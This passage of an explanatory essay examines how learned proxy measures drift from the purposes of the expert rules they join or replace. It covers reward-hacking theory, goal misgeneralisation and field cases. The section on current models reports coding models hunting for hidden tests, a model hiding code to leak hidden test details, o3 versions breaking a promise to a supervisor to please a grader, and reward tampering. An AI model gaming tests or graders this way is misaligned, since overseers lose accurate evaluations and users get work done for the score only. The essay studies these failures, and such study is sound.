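Even careful doctors might respond this way. The grave warning may be a false alarm nine times in ten, while following the trivial one might only mean adding "take with food", which takes no effort.

Ranking warnings by how likely doctors are to accept them puts the trivial warning first, even though the grave one has the greater expected benefit. Over 1,000 such prescriptions, doctors using the old rules would accept about 100 warnings and prevent 10,000 units of harm. With the learned ranking, they would accept about 600 and prevent 600 units. The hospital's chart of accepted warnings would show a sixfold improvement, while the harm prevented would fall by 94 per cent.

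People often call this pattern Goodhart's law. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results, and traces the name to a 1975 paper by Goodhart on British monetary policy.

A measure can look sound until somebody optimises it. Suppose the old rules never displayed the trivial warning, because it wasn't worth interrupting a doctor for, but did display two others. Doctors accepted one of these 5 per cent of the time, preventing harm of 20 each time, and the other 2 per cent of the time, preventing harm of 10. The three warnings on record then have acceptance rates of 10, 5 and 2 per cent and expected benefits of 10, 1 and 0.2. A careful developer who checked the hospital's records would find that acceptance rate ranked the warnings in the same order as expected benefit.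 The problem would appear only when the learning component, which has to experiment, tried a warning that the old rules had never displayed.

### Rules are proxies too

One reply to premise 1 is that the old rules also omitted relevant factors. They ranked warnings by gravity and ignored whether doctors would act on them. If doctors accepted some other grave warning only once in a thousand times, its expected benefit would be 100 × .001 = 0.1, and showing the trivial warning would be expected to do more good. The learned ranking would handle that case correctly, unlike the rules. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also left out relevant information, since it used the same .8 for a healthy child and a dying one.

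Premise 1 therefore has to be a claim that the measure in a particular system omits something the system's rules protected. A general contrast between faithful rules and crude measures is not enough to support it. The claim will sometimes be false. For example, a hospital that could estimate the harm each warning prevents might train its system on expected benefit, and the grave warning would still come first.

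A second reply is that people can at least inspect a written measure. Acceptance is the number of accepted warnings divided by the number displayed, and anyone who reads that formula can see that it does not include harm. Nobody could read a MYCIN certainty factor this way. Critics of metrics tend to overlook this advantage of writing the measure down.

But seeing an omission is easier than judging whether it matters. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Each room has a true value and a proxy value, which may differ.

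| True values of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Values in the proxy | Can the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, it ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

The last two rows use the same proxy, which ignores differences between rooms. It is safe when the kitchen is worth 2 and unsafe when the kitchen is worth 3, so an inspector could not find the problem by reading the proxy alone. The inspector would also need the true values, or at least a good idea of their relative size.

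Counting accepted warnings gives each one a value of 1, but in the example their true values are 100 and 1. The people who wrote the old rules never had to specify the 100, because putting grave warnings first was enough. An inspector who wanted to know how badly the new measure could go wrong would therefore have to ask them for that figure, and they might never have thought about it.

### How much room the learner has

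An omission does no harm if the learner can't act on it. Skalse and colleagues made this precise with a definition that compares two reward functions over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward that policy π earns under each function. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair is hackable if switching from some π to some π′ in the set raises one score and lowers the other. In the hospital, let J₁ be acceptance and J₂ the harm prevented. Switching from the grave warning to the trivial one raises J₁ from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers J₂ from 10 to 0.6, so the pair is hackable. If no switch within the set does this, the pair is *unhackable*, and a learner can raise the proxy by any amount without lowering the true reward.

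The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" implies that unhackable pairs of reward functions are almost useless when the learner can choose freely among policies that choose actions with some randomness. It applies to any set of policies in which, roughly, the learner can nudge every probability a little up or down. On such a set, a pair is unhackable only if one function gives every policy the same value or both functions rank the policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward in a way that changes the ranking is therefore hackable, unless one of the two functions values every policy equally.

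Three hypothetical warnings show why randomness matters so much.

| | Warning A | Warning B | Warning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 10 | 9 | 0 |

If the program must always display the same warning, raising the proxy never lowers the true benefit, because both rows put A first, B second and C last. If the program can instead display A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent of the time, this mixture has a value of 6 on both measures. Always displaying B has a true benefit of 5 and a proxy score of 9, so a learner that moves from the mixture to B raises the proxy and lowers the benefit. To exclude every such reversal, the proxy would have to place B exactly halfway between A and C, as the true benefit does, which would make it the same measure in different units.

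The general proof uses the same arithmetic. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation. If a learner can adjust these weights smoothly, then whenever the measure and the intended goal differ, it can find a mixture of actions that scores better on the measure but worse on the goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, because both sets still have volume. Soar's softmax choice gives every operator some chance of being selected, so the theorem also applies to a Soar program that can learn any Q-values.

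The result is less restrictive for a finite list of policies, which has no volume. In the three-warning example without mixtures, a proxy that assigns scores of 10, 10 and 0 treats A and B as equal but never ranks a worse warning above a better one. A second theorem establishes that some informative proxy of this kind exists for finite lists. This is useful only when the list has at least three policies, because a proxy that distinguishes between two policies must rank them either correctly or incorrectly. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a developer has chosen it. The hospital's choice between a grave and a trivial warning involves only two policies, and acceptance still ranks them in the wrong order.

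A proxy can also be hackable but very unlikely to be hacked. The definition counts any bad switch in the set, however unlikely a learner is to make it, and Skalse and colleagues call this arguably too strict. The definition also treats the two functions alike, so a pair counts as hackable if some elaborate behaviour scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true function. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, a possibility that designers don't need to plan for. So the theorem shows that premise 2 is true of nearly every learner that can choose its probabilities freely, but only in the weak sense that a harmful step is available. Whether the learner takes that step depends on the measure, the data and how strongly training optimises for the measure.

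Fixed rules help by removing policies from the set. Suppose the hospital keeps its rule that any grave warning comes first, and gives the learner a second space on the screen to fill. Training can't displace the grave warning, because every remaining policy displays it. If all four warnings apply to a prescription, the learner will put the trivial one, worth 0.6, in the second space, although another is worth 1. This mistake loses 0.4 in value per prescription. Without the rule, the same learner with the same measure would have lost 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. The rule limits how much damage a poor measure can do, but it doesn't make acceptance a better measure. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards.

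The limit depends on how the rule is worded. This rule guarantees that the grave warning appears, but not that anyone reads it. If the learner keeps filling the second space with trivial advice, doctors may start habitually closing both warnings at once. If acceptance of the grave warning fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the hospital would lose a further 5 per prescription even though the rule was still fully in force.

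### What training teaches

Premise 3 is hardly in doubt for a program that sorts warnings by their recorded acceptance rate, since sorting by that number is all the program does. The premise is less certain for a neural network, because several different learned behaviors could produce the same high score on the training cases.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random. The trained agent still dodged enemies and ran competently to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

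This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which a system does nothing sensible in new surroundings. The reward function was correct throughout. Goal misgeneralisation can happen only if training is varied enough to teach real skill, and if something easier to learn matches the reward during training but stops matching it afterwards, as "go right" did.

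In a further experiment, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was useful to pick up every key. The agent learned to pursue the keys themselves, although they were only a means of opening chests. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

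A little variety in training does much to prevent this. In CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins placed anywhere. But someone had to suspect that the coin's position was the problem before they could vary it.

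The same difficulty could arise at the hospital. Suppose the warnings its doctors accepted most often happened to be the shortest. A network trained on acceptance might learn to prefer short warnings. At a second hospital, where doctors prefer a full explanation, it would keep displaying short ones and its acceptance rate would fall. Its effective goal would be to display short warnings, not to prevent harm or gain acceptance. This is a counterexample to premise 3, but it does not help a defender of the old rules, because the system's goal has still changed. It also weakens the claim that a written measure is easy to inspect, since someone reading the formula for acceptance would have no reason to expect a preference for short warnings.

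*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, takes the point further. It argues that reward reinforces whatever processing in the network led to it, which shapes the system but does not by itself make reward the system's goal. The essay uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer receiving the reward without eating pizza to eating pizza unrewarded.

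Many readers thought that reports of models cheating on tests refuted this. In a later essay, TurnTrout replies that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. *Reward optimisation* means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the code that calculates it. *Specification gaming* means finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. He holds that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

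One of TurnTrout's original arguments was that a system has no information about reward early in training, so it could hardly come to pursue it. He has withdrawn that argument because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He also points out that the experiment with Claude tested only tampering. A model could pursue reward in other ways, and its behaviour might look just like that of a model with other goals.

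Premise 3 requires only specification gaming. The hospital's ranking program puts the trivial warning first even though it has no concept of acceptance and doesn't desire it. Whether a system pursues the measure itself matters more for predicting what else it might do. A system that pursued the acceptance figure would have a reason to corrupt the log where the hospital records it, unlike one that had only learned to display popular warnings.

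### Evidence from current models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that write software. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks and usually count a task as solved when the code passes a set of tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave such models hard, unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find an answer anyway. The attempts escalated from searching the project's history for the official fix, to reading the stored files behind that history, to searching the whole file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the program.

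The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui attributes them to a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak answers. This explanation fits both the pattern and premise 3, but Gui tested finished models and did not observe their training.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported the same behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose "time horizon" it was trying to estimate (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out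 the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model is the same in every row. The rows differ in whether success means passing the test or doing the task as intended, so the gap gives a rough idea of how far the proxy diverged from the purpose on these tasks. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test setting may account for some of the behaviour.

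Neither study shows that training caused the change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues come closer in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), because they had access to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at several points during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its users and developers wanted or what it expected to be rewarded for by the grader, the automatic process that scored its work. The two usually coincide, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

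The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior. The second party is essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style after inferring that users like it too.

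In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one favouring honesty and the other favouring completion of the task. The figures show how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
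|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The same trend appeared in neutral choices, such as between single and double quotation marks, though it was weaker on some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the difference changed comparatively little over the run.

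This is the same kind of test as turning the ice against the mouse, and it is good evidence that training can move a system towards its score. But it comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that OpenAI gives its products.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a cruder example. The user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

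*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines this kind of conflict between an instruction and a hint about reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released product. It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", which suggests that it was not simply obeying whatever stood out in the prompt. Telling it that people would review its reasoning did not entirely stop it from following the reward hint. Even so, according to a comment published with the results, nobody can tell what the model's ultimate goal was, since it might have sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

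A system that gives up the user's task to satisfy a grader comes close to TurnTrout's definition of a reward optimizer. This behavior does not meet his standard for admitting he was wrong, which also requires the system to make such choices reliably in varied settings and try to influence the reward signal itself.

None of this applies to the simplest hospital program, because a table of acceptance rates has no beliefs about graders. This becomes relevant if the hospital replaces the table with a trained language model that can work out how the hospital will judge its warnings.

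### When a changed threshold is a changed goal

Premise 4 is false as it stands. In CoinRun, training selected for collecting coins, but "go right" better predicted what the agent would do. Systems with different aims can also pass the same selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares an AI that seeks reward for a whole episode with one that seeks reward for a single action, and predicts that the two would behave alike in typical cases. A developer who selected for that behaviour could have either one.

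The argument works better if the fourth premise is instead that the system's effective goal is whatever its choices follow when the measure and the old purpose favor different choices. The conclusion then no longer follows automatically, and someone has to check what the system does in those cases.

The check is most useful for small adjustments, where a changed goal is easy to confuse with better pursuit of the old one. Suppose a rule in the hospital program warns about a drug when a patient's kidney function is below 30 per cent of normal, and the learning component raises the threshold to 40. It may have done so because patients between 30 and 40 were coming to harm, which is the kind of improvement the hospital wanted, or because doctors tend to accept the warning for such patients.

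We can tell these apart by comparing two learners. One shows a warning if its expected benefit exceeds 0.5, the harm assigned to interrupting a doctor. The other shows it if doctors accept it at least 30 per cent of the time. For patients between 30 and 40, they respond as follows.

| Situation | Acceptance | Harm prevented | Expected benefit | Learner that follows benefit | Learner that follows acceptance |
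|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 5 | 2.0 | Warns | Warns |
| A safer version of the drug | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | Stops | Warns |
| A busier clinic | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | Warns | Stops |

Today the two learners set the same threshold, so no study of their present behaviour could distinguish them. Their thresholds diverge when the drug becomes safer or the doctors become busier. This suggests that a learned change is a better way of pursuing the old goal if the system would undo it once the original kind of reason for it was gone, and would keep it when only the measure had changed. If the system does the reverse, its goal has changed.

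A developer can apply this test without waiting for a new drug. She can retrain a copy of the program on altered records, first lowering the harm and leaving acceptance unchanged, then lowering acceptance and leaving the harm unchanged. If the hospital's records have no column for harm, she can't make the first alteration, but she already knows the program can't be following harm because it receives no data on it. With a neural network, she should also try the altered cases without retraining, because what the network has learned to follow may differ from what its training rewarded.

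Like the rule against doxycycline, the old rule would also fail this test unless a pharmacist read about the safer version and corrected it. Both she and the learning component can change the threshold, and their changes may conflict. If she reviews each adjustment and reverses those with no medical reason, the combined system still sets the threshold according to harm, though perhaps slowly. If the program makes 500 adjustments a week and she can review only 20, acceptance determines the other 480.

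Another test, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compares a policy's results with those of a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the old rules are the base policy, the hospital's learned ranking counts as reward hacking, because acceptance matched expected benefit among the warnings that the rules displayed, and expected benefit fell from 10 to 0.6 under the learned ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is also closer to what a hospital would want to know first, which is whether patients were better off before.

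But results and goals can change separately. If the old program had displayed warnings in the order programmers entered them, with an average expected benefit of 0.3, ranking them by acceptance would have doubled the harm prevented. That change would not count as reward hacking, yet the program would still rank by acceptance regardless of the harm prevented, and the hospital might notice only when the next trivial warning displaced a grave one. Patients can also do worse under an unchanged goal, because a learner trained to reduce harm may move the kidney threshold the wrong way if it has records of only twenty patients.

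The claim that nobody decided to change the goal also needs qualifying. Somebody chose acceptance as the measure, probably because the program already logged every click, whereas harm shows up weeks later in another department's records, if anyone records it. That choice determined how every later threshold would change, but not what value it would reach. By contrast, the expert who attached .8 to the tetracycline rule was thinking about tetracycline specifically. A pharmacist could approve a formula that correctly ranked every warning then in use without ever agreeing to put the trivial warning ahead of the grave one.

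## Trained components that joined or replaced rules in real use

The hospital that ranked its warnings by acceptance is invented, but several companies have added trained components to real rule systems, or to systems that grew out of rules, and published the results. Most of these accounts come from the firms that built the systems, and those firms chose what to measure and which figures to publish.

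### Cooling two commercial buildings

Many large buildings keep cool with chilled water. Chillers take heat out of the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. A rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, switches the machines on and off and sets a target temperature or flow for each one. Engineers write its rules from experience and basic physics.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes handing most of these decisions to a learner at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provided the rule-based controllers.

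The learner's reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. With that reward alone, the learner would do best by switching everything off. The old rules had kept people comfortable and machines safe without a full list of what that required, so the team had to write one. Building managers could easily recognize a problem when they saw it, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance. They and the engineers came up with 59 limits on the settings the learner could choose and 24 limits on sensor readings.

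The team could have charged the learner a penalty for each reading outside its limit, but found it very hard to get specific penalties out of anyone. A penalty would have fixed how much energy a degree of warmth was worth, just as the greenhouse owner's 0.1 fixed the price of water. They used limits instead. At each step, the program works as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 limits.
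2. Ten neural networks predict how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and how high or low each of the 24 readings would go.
3. The program discards any combination that might push a reading past its limit, with a margin for uncertainty.
4. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of steps it tries a promising combination that it knows less about.

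The first list of limits was wrong in places. Sometimes the limits could not all be met at once. At other times they forbade the learner to do something sensible that the old rules did, and the engineers noticed only because they regularly compared the learner with the rules. The old rules also broke some of the limits, and in several cases the team decided that the problem was the limits rather than the rules, and relaxed them. The managers' stated requirements were evidently a proxy for what they wanted too, and the old rules helped to correct it.

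Some decisions stayed with rules. A chiller should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so it should be turned off only if the others can handle the load for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules for how many chillers to run. The old Sequence of Operations remained as a fallback and took over if the learner found no acceptable combination, if a reading went too far past its limit, or if an operator flipped a switch.

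To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the old rules and the learner for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learner used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Part of the gain came from correcting a fault in the rules. Chillers use less power when the cooling towers supply colder water, but the towers then use more. The old rules handled this trade-off coarsely, keeping the target temperature for the towers' water fixed in conditions where the learner varied it. The learner generally ran the towers harder, and the plant's total consumption fell. A skilled engineer could have found this fault too, but not from the rules alone, because they contained no figure for total energy.

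Another discovery is harder to judge. The water in the building's shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F. The sensor in a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller with a target of 45 produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43. The learner raised the target to 47, which brought the pipe reading up to exactly 45, so the chiller had less cooling to do. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the chiller's sensor was at fault. If the pipe sensor had been reading 2 degrees low, the learner would still have raised the target and sent water at 47 into the building, because it acted on the reading, as the greenhouse controller did with its probe in the compost.

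Similarly, the evidence that people stayed comfortable is that the learner kept within the limits about as often as the old rules did. The size of the savings is also uncertain. A full summer might lower the figure, because the trials ran while the weather was changing between warm and cool, and the learner saved less in hot weather. The engineers had also tuned the old rules before the trials, so a neglected plant might gain more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still counts this as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't accept the better-known cooling of Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

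### Routing requests in Alexa

Fixed rules also produce poor training data. The cooling team had roughly ten times as much data from the Sequence of Operations as from the learner, but excluded it when training the networks. The old rules nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions, so their records contained little evidence about what any other setting would have done.

For each request to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, a router has to choose among thousands of "skills", small applications for things such as music, shopping or the weather. The first routers of this kind used hand-written rules. Engineers then trained models to copy the rules, and later to learn from cases where a user rephrased a request that had gone wrong. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment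 that replaced a router of this last type with one that learns from a measure of user satisfaction. The experiment compares two trained systems, so it can't show how either would have done against the original rules.

The satisfaction measure combines users' feedback, some of it inferred from their behaviour, with the output of other trained models. The new router learns from the old one's logs, so the training procedure has to correct for how often the old router made each choice. It multiplies each recorded reward r by

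π_new(a|x) ÷ π_old(a|x)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the new and old routers give to skill a for request x. If the old router chose a skill 10 per cent of the time and the new one would choose it 30 per cent of the time, a reward of 1 counts as 3. The method fails for a skill that the old router never chose, because the log contains no reward for it. Even for a skill it chose rarely, a few lucky results can make a bad choice look excellent.

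Amazon's engineers therefore limited how far each new router could depart from the current one. For every type of request, they measured the share κ of decisions on which the learned router agreed with the current one, and set a minimum, κ*. If agreement was too low, they sent a fraction of the requests to a model trained to copy the current router. That fraction is

(κ* − κ) ÷ (1 − κ)

If the learned router agrees with the current router on 80 per cent of requests and overall agreement must be at least 90 per cent, the learned router handles .10 ÷ .20, or half, of the requests. The copy handles the other half and agrees with the current router on practically all of them, which makes 90 per cent overall.

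In a trial with about 6 million customers, the team released four versions of the new router a week apart. By the fourth, its decisions matched the old router's about 97.7 per cent of the time. Satisfaction was higher than with the old router and generally rose with each version, though it fell slightly from the third to the fourth. The team had predicted this drop from the logs but released the fourth version because the drop was within their tolerance.

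In one of the paper's few examples, the old router sent "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to shopping, while the new one sent it to a skill that answers questions. The new router did worse on some other requests, such as "play announcement", which it treated as a request to fetch a message. The seasoning question was clearly not an attempt to buy something, but the engineers who chose the examples also designed the measure.

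A follow-up, Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, let people write a separate limit for each subject. One of its test configurations reads almost like a small rule base:

| Subject of the request | Minimum agreement with the current router | Maximum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99% | 100% |
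| Music | 90% | 97% |
| General knowledge | 80% | 95% |
| Everything else | 98% | 100% |

Kachuee and Lee explain that sudden changes in a subject such as shopping can directly cost the company revenue. A measure of satisfaction may not reflect that loss, so the limits help protect against it. But they are blunt and also block improvements. If the current router sends 3 per cent of shopping requests to the wrong skill, a new version can correct only a third of those mistakes. The maximum is odder, because it penalises the learner for agreeing with the current router too often about general knowledge, even when it has found no better choice. The engineers wanted the learner to explore, and because exploring risks mistakes, they had to choose where to allow it.

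In a second trial, on about 6 million customers, Kachuee and Lee compared two ways of enforcing at least 99 per cent agreement with the current router on every subject. The earlier method, which divided requests between two models, agreed 98.1 per cent of the time and left satisfaction unchanged. The new method, which builds the limits into training, agreed 99.1 per cent of the time and raised satisfaction by 0.19 per cent. The gain is small, although Amazon's engineers regard even 1 per cent as significant in a system that people have already tuned heavily.

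These limits apply to one update at a time. If a router is updated weekly and each version must agree with the previous one on at least 99 per cent of requests, it could in principle differ from its starting point on 52 per cent of requests after a year without breaking the limit. It would keep what the first rules got right only as long as the satisfaction measure, or somebody checking the results, continued to support it.

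### Google's advice on old rules and first objectives

Engineers who add learning to a rule system have to decide what to do with the rules they already have. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, advises them not to throw the old rules away, since they usually contain much of the team's intuition about the problem. He suggests four ways to use them:

- Apply the rule before the learner does anything. If a spam filter has already blacklisted a sender, it should just block the message.
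- Give the rule's result to the learner as an input.
- Give the learner the separate facts that the rule combined, such as an app's number of installs and the length of its text.
- Build the rule into the quantity that the learner tries to raise. For example, a team that wants downloads but also quality could multiply an app's downloads by its average number of stars.

The guide presents these as engineering options, but they differ in how much authority the rule keeps. Only the first guarantees that the rule's decision stands. When the rule is an input, it is only evidence, and the learner can use it in ways that the people who wrote it would have opposed. Suppose the hospital gives its learner the input "the old rules call this warning grave". Because doctors rarely accepted the grave warning, a learner trained on acceptance would learn that "grave" predicts rejection and rank grave warnings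 lower. Zinkevich reports a milder version of this, in which teams add inputs meant to make results more varied or more personal and find that the learner gives them less weight than expected, or even the opposite sign.

The fourth option requires the team to decide how many extra downloads make up for a lower rating. If the learner is trained to increase downloads multiplied by stars, an app with 1,000 downloads and two stars scores the same as one with 500 downloads and four stars. A team that had only used a rule against promoting badly rated apps would not have needed to set that tradeoff.

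For a first objective, Zinkevich recommends something simple that the team can observe directly and attribute to the system, such as whether a user clicked on a link. He advises against using machine learning to work out whether users are happy. He writes that teams often disagree about the true objective and that "there is often no 'true' objective". He therefore recommends training on the simple measure and adding a "policy layer", a small set of rules that makes the final adjustments to the ranking. The hospital's rule that a grave warning always comes first works similarly.

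People also judge the result by more than the objective. In one of Zinkevich's examples, an engineer called Alice improves a model that predicts app installs. Installs go up in a live test, but the number of daily users falls by 5 per cent, and the team decides not to release the model. Another example is more awkward for anyone who wants to write down the team's objective:

| Version | Daily users | Revenue per day |
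|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | $4 million |
| B | 2 million | $2 million |

Zinkevich expects that a team running either A or B would be unlikely to switch to the other. No score based only on users and revenue can rank A above B for one team and B above A for the other. The score would also have to include which version the team already has, much as the utility function for LEX had to include the order in which facts arrived. The reluctance to switch is sensible, because the figures are only predictions and any change carries a risk. So a team can train every component on an explicit objective and still make its final decisions without one.

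The examples in Zinkevich's guide date from the days of Google Plus, but its advice about measures is still useful. That advice comes from experience, not controlled comparisons. Zinkevich says that early on, nearly every metric tends to improve whichever one the team optimises. Later, some metrics start to fall as others rise, and the team may have to change its first objective.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

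Health care costs meet Zinkevich's first two conditions well, since they are simple and always recorded. Health systems in the United States have used commercial programs to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score from one such program.

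A program predicted what a patient's care would cost. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients, so cost understated how ill they were. This is a case of label choice, the choice of what a learner should predict, and not a documented replacement of rules.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, and proper care for either would cost $10,000 a year. One gets all of it, but the other has trouble reaching a clinic and gets only $7,000 worth. A program that predicts cost perfectly scores them at 10,000 and 7,000. If the second patient kept getting 70% of the care she needed, she would have to be ill enough to need about $14,300 worth before she scored 10,000. More data or a better model wouldn't help, because the program already predicts cost perfectly.

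According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is a calculation, so it doesn't show how patients fared after a correction.

Rules would not necessarily have been fairer. A rule such as "offer help to anyone with three hospital visits last year" also depends on who can get to a hospital, and its fault might be harder to trace, especially if it were one of several hundred rules with different conditions. Here the researchers could compare one quantity, cost, with signs of uncontrolled illness. But having an explicit measure was not enough to expose the problem, because the program's developers had it for years before anyone outside made that comparison.

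### Rubrics that turn rules into a score

Developers of language models have also gone in the opposite direction. They start with a learner and write rules in order to score it. This is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests, but no such test exists for medical advice or a short story. The developers therefore write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. If all the weights w are positive and s is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the reward is

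R = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed set of principles to every task. Recent rubrics are specific to each question.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 39.2 to 45.6 on the average of seven benchmarks. Most of the improvement was in writing and in answering research questions. Training the same model to imitate good example answers, without any reward, brought it to 45.0, so the rubric reward may have contributed less than it appears.

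The if-then rule "If the patient may be having a heart attack, send them to hospital" decides what to do whenever it applies, but as a line in a rubric it is only worth a certain number of points, which an answer can make up elsewhere. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for sending the patient to hospital, 1 for explaining why, 1 for advice on what to do while waiting, and 1 each for six general tips about diet, exercise and so on, for a maximum of 13.

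| Answer | Points added separately | Points if related criteria must hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Short: hospital, reason and advice while waiting | 7/13 = .54 | 7/13 = .54 |
| Long: everything except sending the patient to hospital | 8/13 = .62 | 6/13 = .46 |

When each criterion is scored separately, the long answer, which could kill the patient, gets the higher total. The right-hand column shows the scores under ProRubric, the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. ProRubric groups related criteria and gives points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The long answer then gets no points for the reason it gives or for its advice on what to do while waiting. But the group scores are still added together, so two more tips in the rubric would put the long answer ahead again, by 8 points to 7.

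The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the experiments. After ordinary rubric training on medical questions, the model's score on detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in verbose text.

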